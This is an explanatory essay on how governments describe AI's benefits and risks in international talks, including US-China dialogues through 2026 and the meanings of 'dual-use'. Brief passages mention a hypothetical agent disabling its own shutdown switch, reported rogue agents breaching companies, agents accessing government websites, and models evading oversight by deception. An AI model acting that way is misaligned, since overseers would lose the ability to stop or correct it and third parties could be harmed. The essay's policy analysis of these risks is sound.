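# AI as a dual-use technology in talks between governments: shared recognition of benefits and risks, and whether it leads rivals to cooperate

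## Where governments discuss AI and what their agreements can do

Since 2023, heads of government and their ministers have met repeatedly to discuss artificial intelligence (AI). In most of the texts they have agreed, they state that AI brings both large benefits and serious risks. Rival governments have endorsed such texts together. In September 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a channel for warnings about AI incidents, according to the White House account reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

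The two governments compete over the same technology. The United States uses export controls (legal limits on selling a technology abroad) to keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers, and companies in both countries race to build the most capable models. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the new agreement alongside Trump's remark that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the two presidents held hands and briefly hugged when they met again that November, but that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) said that the countries share the risk from AI and remain competitors.

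Governments that recognise a common danger may begin to act differently towards each other. But recognising it may also require so little of a rival that it signs and carries on as before. Judging which is the case requires knowing who took part and what kind of text they produced, because some texts create legal duties and others only record one side's account of a conversation.

### Frontier models and the companies that build them

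Much of the diplomacy concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. A general model can write, program, translate and analyse images, whereas older systems did one job each. A frontier model from 2023 is ordinary by 2026, so a rule written for "frontier models" covers different systems each year unless its drafters set a measurable threshold.

Few organisations can afford to build one. To train a frontier model, a developer runs tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months while a program adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to fit enormous quantities of text, images and code. The chips, the data centres and the electricity can cost hundreds of millions of dollars before the developer has earned anything, and the engineers who know how to run such a project are scarce. The American firms OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have this money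 or partners who supply it. So do Chinese firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in the year 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from all of Europe. ("Notable" is a wider class than "frontier", so the count gives the proportions only roughly.)

An agreement between Washington and Beijing could in principle cover most frontier models, while one among a hundred other states could not. Neither government builds these models itself, so each would have to impose rules on private companies at home to keep any promise about them.

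### The forums

The series of AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi have hosted since. The host invites governments, AI companies and researchers, and the meeting can produce a joint declaration and voluntary pledges from companies. The series has no founding treaty or permanent staff, so each host can choose the theme. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit".

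All 193 member states of the United Nations have a seat in the General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions and set up new bodies. The Security Council, which has fifteen members, can issue decisions that bind every state unless one of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) vetoes them. It has debated AI since July 2023. In 2025 the General Assembly also established the *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a separate meeting open to all governments and to companies, academics and civil society. Its website describes AI's opportunities and risks as equally real and too large for any country to address alone. The Dialogue's stated purpose is to have governance reflect the priorities of all nations, not only the most technologically advanced. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chair the Dialogue, which exists for discussion and the exchange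 of good practice and cannot make rules.

Bilateral talks involve two governments and can produce anything from a treaty to an agreement to meet again. Much depends on which ministries attend. When American and Chinese officials met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, diplomats and security officials led the delegations. In September 2026 the subject passed to the officials who negotiate tariffs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, and their teams discussed a channel for AI concerns, as eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reported. The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva, but China's commerce ministry described this as their first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander (2026),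 in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recall that the Geneva meeting stalled and advise both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts.

Governments discuss military AI in separate forums. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. At these summits, governments meet with companies and academics and can endorse non-binding principles. In Geneva, the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The parties can add binding protocols to the treaty, as they did in 1995 when they banned blinding laser weapons, but they work by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

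Three older groups take up AI among many other subjects:

- The G7 brings together the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, with the European Union, and can issue leaders' statements and voluntary codes such as the one it published for AI developers in October 2023. China is not a member.
- The G20 joins large rich and developing economies, the United States and China among them, with the European Union and the African Union, and can issue a leaders' declaration if all agree.
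- The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) gathers 21 economies around the Pacific, again including both countries, and can issue non-binding declarations by consensus.

The G20 and APEC matter to American and Chinese talks because they put the two presidents in the same city. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters after a G7 meeting on 10 November 2026 that he expected AI to come up at both the G20 and APEC. He described talks between the two countries "at a technical level" with nothing yet to announce, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

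### Treaties, declarations, resolutions and readouts

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it under international law. A government usually joins by signing the treaty and later ratifying it as its constitution requires. In the United States, ratification normally requires the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. A state that breaks a treaty it has joined violates international law, though there may be no court that can make it comply. The first treaty devoted to AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states, opened for signature in September 2024. The United States helped to draft it, but China did not. It does not cover national defence.

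A declaration is a joint text that states agreed views and creates no legal duty. Its signatories usually "recognise", "affirm" or "resolve", whereas parties to a treaty "shall" do something. Governments can agree on a declaration in weeks, without parliamentary approval. Declarations can still have effects. The Helsinki Final Act, which the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states signed in 1975, was not binding, but dissidents in Eastern Europe organised around its passages on human rights and quoted them at their own governments for years. The effect depended on people who had a reason to hold the signatories to what they had agreed.

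A resolution of the United Nations General Assembly expresses the view of the states that support it. Each member has one vote, and on most matters the resolution is a recommendation. The Assembly has authority over the UN's own budget and organisation, so it could create the Global Dialogue but could not order any country to regulate a frontier model. In March 2024, members adopted the first General Assembly resolution devoted to AI without a vote. This shows that no state chose to force a vote, but it is weak evidence that every state intended to follow the resolution.

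Departments of different governments also sign memoranda of understanding, which usually set out working procedures without legal force. In September 2026 the American and Chinese militaries agreed to conclude one on crisis communication, according to People's Daily Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). It concerns military crises in general, and the Chinese text lists it separately from the agreement on AI.

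A readout is one government's published account of a meeting. The other side does not approve it, and each government chooses what to include. Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, and the White House issued its fact sheet on 17 May (Heritage Foundation, *Predictability Without Breakthrough*). Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the fact sheet with the Chinese account. Both governments claimed to have secured stability, but the White House presented a package of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the relationship. Liu concludes that they meant different things by "stability".

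The American and Chinese accounts of the September summit agree much more closely. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence" or "SI", the term Trump now prefers for AI in general, and says the next exchange will take place "by November 2026". The list in People's Daily Online uses "AI" and places the exchange "in November 2026". The two passages otherwise match, and when rivals separately publish the same commitment, there is good reason to believe they made it.

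A point that only one government reports deserves more caution. In China's readout of the September talks, Xi tells Trump that the two countries can jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*. China's own list of eight outcomes contains no undertaking on misuse, so the readout records a proposal or a hope, not a settled commitment. An official's remarks to the press deserve even more caution. On 20 November 2026, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A day earlier, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) had reported that in the same talks Xi called for human control of AI, while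 Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. The two reports are compatible, because a president can accept a principle for the armed forces and oppose general regulation. But Bessent's interview alone cannot establish what wording the Chinese side accepted, or whether any agreed wording exists.

### Official and unofficial talks

All these texts come from official talks, which diplomats call Track 1. Participants speak for their governments and can commit them, so they tend to keep to their instructions. In Track 2 talks, academics, retired officials, engineers and other experts meet without authority to commit anyone. They can suggest ideas that a serving official could not, find out which objections are serious, and report back to their governments. Some meetings, called Track 1.5, mix the two, with officials attending in a private capacity.

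During the Cold War, the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together physicists from the West and the Soviet Union to discuss nuclear weapons at times when their governments had little official contact. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have similarly brought together Chinese and Western researchers since October 2023. At their meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on a list of "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The list was not binding on any government.

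Unofficial (Track 2) talks can also help settle what officials will discuss. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November AI dialogue between China and the US discuss?"), an article reprinted on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, draws on conversations with core participants in Track 2 talks, a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator. Its writers, who run a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, thought the prospects for cooperation had improved over the previous few months. They set out three subjects for the official dialogue: a common definition and grading of major risks; rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information; and a place for more countries in the discussion. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told them that time had been very short in September and that the two governments planned to take up specific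 questions in November. The article is useful evidence of what some people on the Chinese side wanted, but it does not set out an agreed agenda.

### Main meetings, 2023 to 2026

*The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) observes that AI was a major topic at both the UN General Assembly and the White House in September 2026. The last meeting of the period is the G20 summit in December, which the United States is due to host (Xinhua, *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, 2026).

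| Date | Meeting or decision | Place |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | First REAIM summit on military AI | The Hague |
| May 2023 | G7 summit; start of the Hiroshima process on AI | Hiroshima |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Park |
| March 2024 | First General Assembly resolution devoted to AI | New York |
| May 2024 | US-China official talks on AI | Geneva |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul |
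| September 2024 | Second REAIM summit | Seoul |
| September 2024 | UN Summit of the Future; Global Digital Compact | New York |
| November 2024 | Meeting of Presidents Joe Biden and Xi | Lima |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Paris |
| August 2025 | General Assembly resolution creating the Global Dialogue | New York |
| October 2025 | Trump-Xi meeting | Busan |
| February 2026 | Third REAIM summit | A Coruña |
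| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi |
| 14–15 May 2026 | Trump-Xi summit | Beijing |
| July 2026 | First UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Geneva |
| 20 September 2026 | Bessent-He talks | New York |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi's state visit to the United States | Washington |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump-Xi meeting at APEC | Shenzhen |
| December 2026 (due) | G20 summit | United States |

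## What "dual-use" means when it is said of AI

Diplomats often call AI "dual-use", and they may mean any of three things. Export-control lawyers call a product dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. Biologists call research dual-use if the same results could help people or harm them. In general discussion of AI, the term often means only that the technology is useful in almost every field. These senses overlap, but each draws attention to different systems and dangers, so two governments can both call AI dual-use without having the same concerns.

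### Civilian and military use

Governments first needed the term "dual-use" to regulate trade. A state that wants to keep weapons from its enemies has to watch ordinary goods too, because a machine tool that cuts parts for cars may also cut parts for missiles. The European Union adopted its first common rules on exporting such goods in 1994, and the present version is Regulation (EU) 2021/821. According to the official summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, dual-use items include software and technology and have both civil and military purposes. The European Parliament's *List of dual-use items* (2021) explains that they also include items that may contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

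A company needs an authorisation to export anything on the regulation's common list. Global Sanctions, a reference site on trade restrictions, includes pathogens, lasers, advanced machine tools, cryptography and high-specification semiconductors among the main categories. Tanks and rifles are not on the common list because goods designed specially for military use have separate lists. The drafters set a technical threshold for many items. For instance, many thermal cameras are exempt from the strictest controls if they record no more than nine frames a second, which an exporter can check on the manufacturer's data sheet.

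Much of the EU list follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states have coordinated their export controls since 1996. The members, including the United States and Russia, agree on a list of dual-use goods and a list of munitions, and each member applies both lists through its own laws. The arrangement is not a treaty, and China is not a member.

Export-control law does not treat military use as wrong in itself. European companies sell dual-use goods to friendly armies, and officials mainly ask who will receive an item and for what purpose. But the EU has already extended the term "dual-use" to some extent beyond civilian and military use. Its 2021 regulation also covers cyber-surveillance technology, which a police force might use to violate human rights with no army involved.

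The civil-military sense fits many AI systems. A model that finds damaged crops in satellite images may also find parked aircraft in them. This overlap makes limits on military AI hard to verify and helps explain the disputes over chips.

### Beneficial and harmful use

In the life sciences, the term took on a moral meaning. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), by a US National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink, described a "dual use" dilemma in which the techniques that had transformed medicine and agriculture could also help someone make biological weapons. The committee had released its findings in 2003, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*.

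The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Biosecurity and Dual-Use Research in the Life Sciences* describes both this meaning and the civil-military one. In biology, the worry is about knowledge as much as goods. A scientist may publish an experiment meant to improve public health, and a terrorist may then read it without any goods crossing a border for customs officers to inspect.

Whether a use of AI is military is a separate question from whether it is harmful. An air-defence system is military, but the government that owns it considers it beneficial, while a program that imitates voices to defraud pensioners is harmful and need not have any military role. The distinction matters to rival governments because they can usually agree that fraud and bioterrorism are harmful, but each regards its own military uses as legitimate.

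### Uses in every field

Economists call steam power, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because each spread through most of the economy and led to further inventions. People who call AI dual-use often mean something like this. The word "dual" doesn't fit this meaning well, because AI has far more than two uses.

The general-purpose sense implies very little about danger. Electricity has uses in every field, including torture, but few people would learn anything from hearing it called dual-use. Still, governments worry about modern models as a class because of their breadth, and US officials included that breadth in their legal definition. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, observed that the Biden administration called highly capable general-purpose models such as GPT-4 "dual-use foundation models".

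### The American definition of 2023

President Joe Biden signed the order containing that definition on 30 October 2023. It stands in section 3(k) of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), and a model had to meet every one of these conditions:

- The developer trained the model "on broad data", in a way that "generally uses self-supervision". In self-supervised training a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data, such as the next word of a sentence, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.
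- The model has "at least tens of billions of parameters", the internal numbers that training adjusts. This is the only numerical condition, and it measures size, which is an imperfect guide to what a model can do.
- It is useful "across a wide range of contexts". A model that only reads X-rays fails this condition however large it is.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

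The text gives three examples of such tasks, and its wording ("such as") allows for others. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in many kinds of target. Or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

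Under the final sentence of the definition, a model still counted if its developer added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous capabilities. The drafters presumably knew that people can often remove or bypass such safeguards, and they judged a model by what it could do without them.

The definition combines the general-purpose sense (a wide range of contexts) with the life-science sense (a capability that could do grave harm), and it does not contain the words "civilian" or "military". Its example about evading human control fits neither sense, because it concerns how a model behaves, not how someone uses it. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, called this an "as-yet speculative risk" in its 2024 report on openly available models.

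### What replaced it

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three days later he signed an order making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The new order defines only "artificial intelligence", using the definition in an existing statute, and gives no new name to the most dangerous models.

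In June 2026, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) introduced a new term, "covered frontier model", and instructed agencies to decide when a model is one. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects government networks, makes the decision with the help of classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities. This threshold has no counterpart to the weapons and evasion examples of 2023. Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

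The older idea has outlasted the term. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, interprets the order as treating advanced models as "potential dual-use tools" and compares them with the sensors, lasers and avionics that Wassenaar members control. Unlike the thresholds for lasers, which exporters can look up, the NSA's tests are secret. In September the administration had still not published the voluntary framework that it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Although the framework is described as voluntary, the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

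On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in executive-branch documents (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Its justification, that the technology enables new achievements in science, medicine and "nearly every other domain of human endeavor", is close to the general-purpose sense. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that the order keeps the old statutory definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That seems to include spam filters. The new name therefore does not separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Agencies still use both terms.

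### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a user intends, as when a criminal uses a model to write convincing fraudulent letters. An accident is harm from a failure that nobody intended. Loss of control is harm from a system that people can no longer direct or stop.

The life-science sense of "dual-use" fits misuse well, because it assumes that somebody chooses between a good purpose and a bad one. Accidents and loss of control require no such choice. A bank's fraud-detection model might wrongly freeze the wages of ten thousand customers, even though the bank, the developer and the customers all wanted it to detect fraud. Or an engineer might tell an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) to keep a service running, and the agent might disable the switch that would shut it down. The harm would then come from how the agent pursued a good purpose.

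Biden's drafters recognised the difference between misuse and accident, warning elsewhere in the 2023 order that "mistakes by or misuse of AI could harm patients". Evasion of human control fits awkwardly in their definition of a dual-use model, but they included it, presumably because they wanted the category to cover more than its name does.

Loss of control looked more hypothetical in 2024 than it does now. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed its testing framework weeks after "rogue agents breached companies". Such incidents can be hard to categorise, since an agent may break into a computer through an ordinary error, because someone told it to, or because its operators could not stop it. Investigators have to find out which, because the remedies differ. A company can reduce misuse by restricting who may use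 a model, and accidents by testing the system where people will rely on it and watching for errors. To guard against loss of control, it has to limit what an agent can reach and keep a reliable way to stop it.

Officials who think of AI only as dual-use may therefore favor restrictions on access and neglect risks that do not come from misuse. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift in American policy since 2023 from "AI safety", which includes giving systems human values, to "AI security", which includes protecting them from attack. The shift is incomplete. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump directed national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", qualities that guard against accidents and loss of control. Some members of Congress want to go further, with rules that would apply even if nobody had misused a model. *The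 strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft SAFE AI Act that would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and would let a government body require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development.

### Three hard cases

An estimated 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. In August 2026 researchers at the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in it with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI funded. A team at Wiz, a security company that Google owns, later independently found the same flaw and a second one, using models from Google and OpenAI (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, maintainers, researchers and security companies then spent two months on a coordinated response.

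Details of the PHP vulnerabilities leaked before the planned announcement (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). Several security companies saw attempted attacks before PHP's maintainers released the fixes on 21 October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*). One of them, WatchTowr, did not establish in its report who was behind the attempts or how many organisations they had compromised (Alspach, 2026).

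Finding software flaws with AI is a nearly pure case of dual use in the life-science sense. A defender has to find a flaw and often prove that it is dangerous, and an attacker has to do the same work. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reported that researchers with AI took two weeks to turn a two-year-old bug, which had stumped human developers, into working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). The researchers reported their findings, whereas a criminal would have kept them secret, but the model would be the same in either case. The civil-military sense adds little here, because criminals, spies and armies would all want such a flaw.

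OpenAI presented the discovery as evidence that AI can find serious flaws before criminals do. Calif was more cautious. Its researchers had used only generally available models and thought their knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model, Constantin wrote. If they are right, an attacker still needs expertise but does not need access to a secret model.

A discovery in cryptography can be harder to sort. Lattice cryptography protects information with mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions, and its designers intend it to withstand quantum computers. Suppose an AI model finds a new attack on one lattice scheme and proofs that support the security of several others, and its developer publishes everything.

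Both the attack and the proofs can help or harm. Cryptographers learn which schemes to trust partly by trying to break them, so a published attack can protect people who would otherwise have relied on a weak scheme. A proof that a scheme is secure helps everyone who uses it, including criminals and hostile armies. The civil-military sense of "dual-use" fits this case better than the beneficial-harmful sense, since banks and armed forces both depend on encryption and export-control lists have long included it. Whether the attack helps or harms depends mostly on who learns of it and whether they can replace the weak scheme in time.

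In December 2026, Hashim and colleagues reported that the US National Security Agency had called for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The term "dual-use" stops being helpful when an AI system causes harm by accident during its intended use. For example, a program that ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor could save lives, but it could also rank a patient with an unusual kind of heart attack too low because its training records contained few such cases.

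An army field hospital could install the same triage program, so one could argue that it is dual-use in the civil-military sense, but that label would not help anyone make it safer. The program is not general-purpose, and it would be an unlikely weapon. It would also have fallen outside the American definition of 2023, which required a model to be usable in a wide range of contexts. The EU regulates such programs under a different law, the AI Act, which lists emergency triage systems among its high-risk uses. The triage model would easily pass a test for dangerous capabilities, but the Act's classification depends on where people rely on a system and what happens to them if it fails.

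### Whether so broad a term can guide policy

Critics can fairly object that "dual-use" gives no guidance if it applies to every AI system, since kitchen knives and fertiliser can also be used for good and harm. A government that signs a text calling AI dual-use has not said which systems it would restrict, or whether it would restrict any. Official usage gives the objection some support. In its 2024 report, NTIA used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, then noted that not all foundation models have dual-use capabilities. The agency was therefore no longer using "dual-use" to distinguish the models that have those capabilities from the ones that don't.

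The best reply is that officials can classify particular capabilities even when the whole field is dual-use. According to the National Research Council, Fink's committee identified seven types of "experiments of concern", such as making an infectious agent more lethal or making vaccines useless against it. It recommended that existing biosafety committees at some 400 American institutions review these experiments first, and did not propose to restrict biology as a whole. The covered frontier model category of 2026 applies the same approach to cyber capabilities. NTIA also took this approach in 2024 to openly available model weights (the trained parameters, which anyone can download and modify). It found too little evidence to justify restricting them, but recommended that the government keep the option to restrict "certain future classes" if the risks came to outweigh the benefits.

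This reply seems right as far as misuse goes, though classifying a model is harder than classifying a laser because models gain abilities with each release and users can add others afterwards. A difficulty that the National Research Council raised about biology also applies to AI. The Council expected that regulating American researchers alone would have little effect because knowledge and tools had already spread so widely, and it proposed an international forum to encourage similar measures elsewhere. The American threshold for frontier models rests on classified tests, so Chinese officials could not adopt it even if they wished to. The two governments would first have to agree on a description of the dangerous capabilities that both were willing to put in writing.

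## How different governments describe AI's benefits and risks

Governments have already written a good deal about AI's dangers, each in its own name. Almost all of them mention benefits too, so anyone who only checks for both words will find agreement everywhere. Five questions bring out the differences:

- Which comes first, the benefit or the risk?
- How specific is the risk? "Challenges" could mean anything, whereas "help with making nerve agents" tells officials what to test for.
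- Whom or what do the authors blame for it? They might name criminals, a foreign rival, a dominant company, regulators or the technology itself.
- Who should receive the benefit?
- What remedy do they propose?

Whether a government mentions benefits or risks first is the weakest evidence of the five, because officials often open with good news out of politeness. The remedy it proposes is the strongest, because somebody usually has to spend money or give up some freedom to carry it out. Whom a government blames for the risks often predicts its remedy. A government that fears terrorists will want to screen customers, and one that fears a rival's monopoly will ask for access to the technology.

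### The United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 begins with AI's potential for both "promise and peril". It mentions benefits first, but the first of its eight policy principles is safety and security. The harms it lists include fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security, and it attributes them mostly to irresponsible use. To address these harms, the order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. The Commerce Department also set up an AI Safety Institute.

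Vice President JD Vance took a very different position at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, which was "the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He set out four aims: to keep American AI the world's standard, avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias, and make it create jobs for American workers.

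Vance did describe risks, some in detail, but he blamed different people for them. He warned that regulators could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", and that large companies might ask for safety rules to protect themselves from smaller competitors. He said authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, military intelligence and propaganda, and that countries buying cheap equipment from them were letting those governments into their information networks. He therefore proposed fewer rules and stronger protection of American chips and models against theft.

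Near the end of his speech, Vance recalled holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword the day before. He compared AI to such weapons, which he said are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools of liberty and prosperity in the right ones. This is "dual-use" in the sense of a technology that can do both good and harm, and Vance concluded that those who would use AI well should not hold back. He added that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window", but the only measure he proposed was protecting the technology from adversaries.

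Trump's statement at the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July 2025, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is more precise about danger than Vance's speech. It warns that the most powerful systems may soon create new national security risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The plan assigns the testing of American models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the new name of the AI Safety Institute. According to the plan, because America leads in AI, dangers in its models are probably a preview of what adversaries will have later.

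On biology, they said AI could lead to cures for new diseases but could also give "malicious actors" new ways to make pathogens. They proposed requiring laboratories with federal funding to order synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen both the sequence and the customer. They also described a risk that involves no enemy, which is that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes the model's behaviour hard to predict where lives are at stake, so they proposed a research programme on interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings) and control.

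America's AI Action Plan also told the federal standards agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risk. In 2023, the Biden administration had named disinformation and discrimination among AI's harms. No technical change had eliminated either risk since then, so an administration's list of risks reflects its politics as well as its evidence.

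Abroad, the plan called for exporting American chips, models and standards to every country willing to join an American alliance, and for denying advanced chips to adversaries. According to the plan, the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and other bodies had produced burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and Chinese companies had influenced standards for facial recognition.

By 2026, Trump's officials were describing international rules on AI as themselves a danger. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. He also warned of developing countries "falling behind" in adopting AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The United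 States offered them its technology, with a new World Bank fund and a volunteer corps to help them use it. In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and urged governments to see AI mainly "through the lens of opportunity", as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported.

Kratsios had to reconcile this position with the new dialogue with China in September. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes him as saying that the United States is committed to diplomacy on the technology but that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios also rejected "a globalist scheme of control". He did not explain how to tell when dialogue has become governance, although an agreement between two governments on what counts as an AI incident is arguably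 a small shared rule.

Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects to an earlier statement of the same kind, arguing that national sovereignty will not protect Americans from a pandemic if someone abroad uses AI to help make a pathogen. This is a good argument against relying on national measures alone. Kratsios could reply that governments can warn each other without a central authority, but he would then need to show that warnings are enough.

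Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI is "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements" that need careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he also opposed "any form of robust regulation", while Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation". A president who opposes all robust regulation leaves much less room for a safety agreement than one who objects only to rules from international bodies. "Globalist" seems more likely, since it matches Kratsios's language and Trump had ordered classified tests of frontier models in June.

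In the United States, the response remained largely voluntary. On 29 September, company executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. The commentator Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to impose penalties. Days before the signing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

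### China

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from the same day, describes AI as bringing "major opportunities and hard-to-predict risks". The initiative's full text, the ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), makes nearly the same pairing, also with opportunities first.

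China's Global AI Governance Initiative called for joint action against misuse by terrorists, "extreme forces" and organised criminals, which an American official could readily endorse. But it also opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI, and "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development. It did not name the United States, but the target was clear because Washington had tightened its export controls on AI chips the day before Xi Jinping announced the initiative.

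China asked for tests and rules graded by the level of risk, for AI that "always remains under human control", and for systems that people can review, monitor and trace. It also asked for open-source sharing, more influence for developing countries, and talks within the United Nations on an institution to govern AI. Some of these requests conflict. If a developer publishes a capable model openly, both hospitals in poor countries and the terrorists China wanted to stop can use it.

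The initiative also calls on countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", including the security of the state, so the phrase is broader than the trade-off between profit and safety engineering that an English reader may see in it. A government that promises *anquan* may mean that models will not escape human control, that foreigners will not steal data, or that chatbots will not spread political dissent. Chinese leaders had also paired development with security in general economic policy before they applied the pairing to AI, so its use here is weak evidence of a considered judgment about AI.

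The China AI Safety and Development Association has both safety and development in its name. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as China's counterpart to the safety institutes in other countries. The British and American institutes were originally named for safety alone, and both governments have since removed that word from the names.

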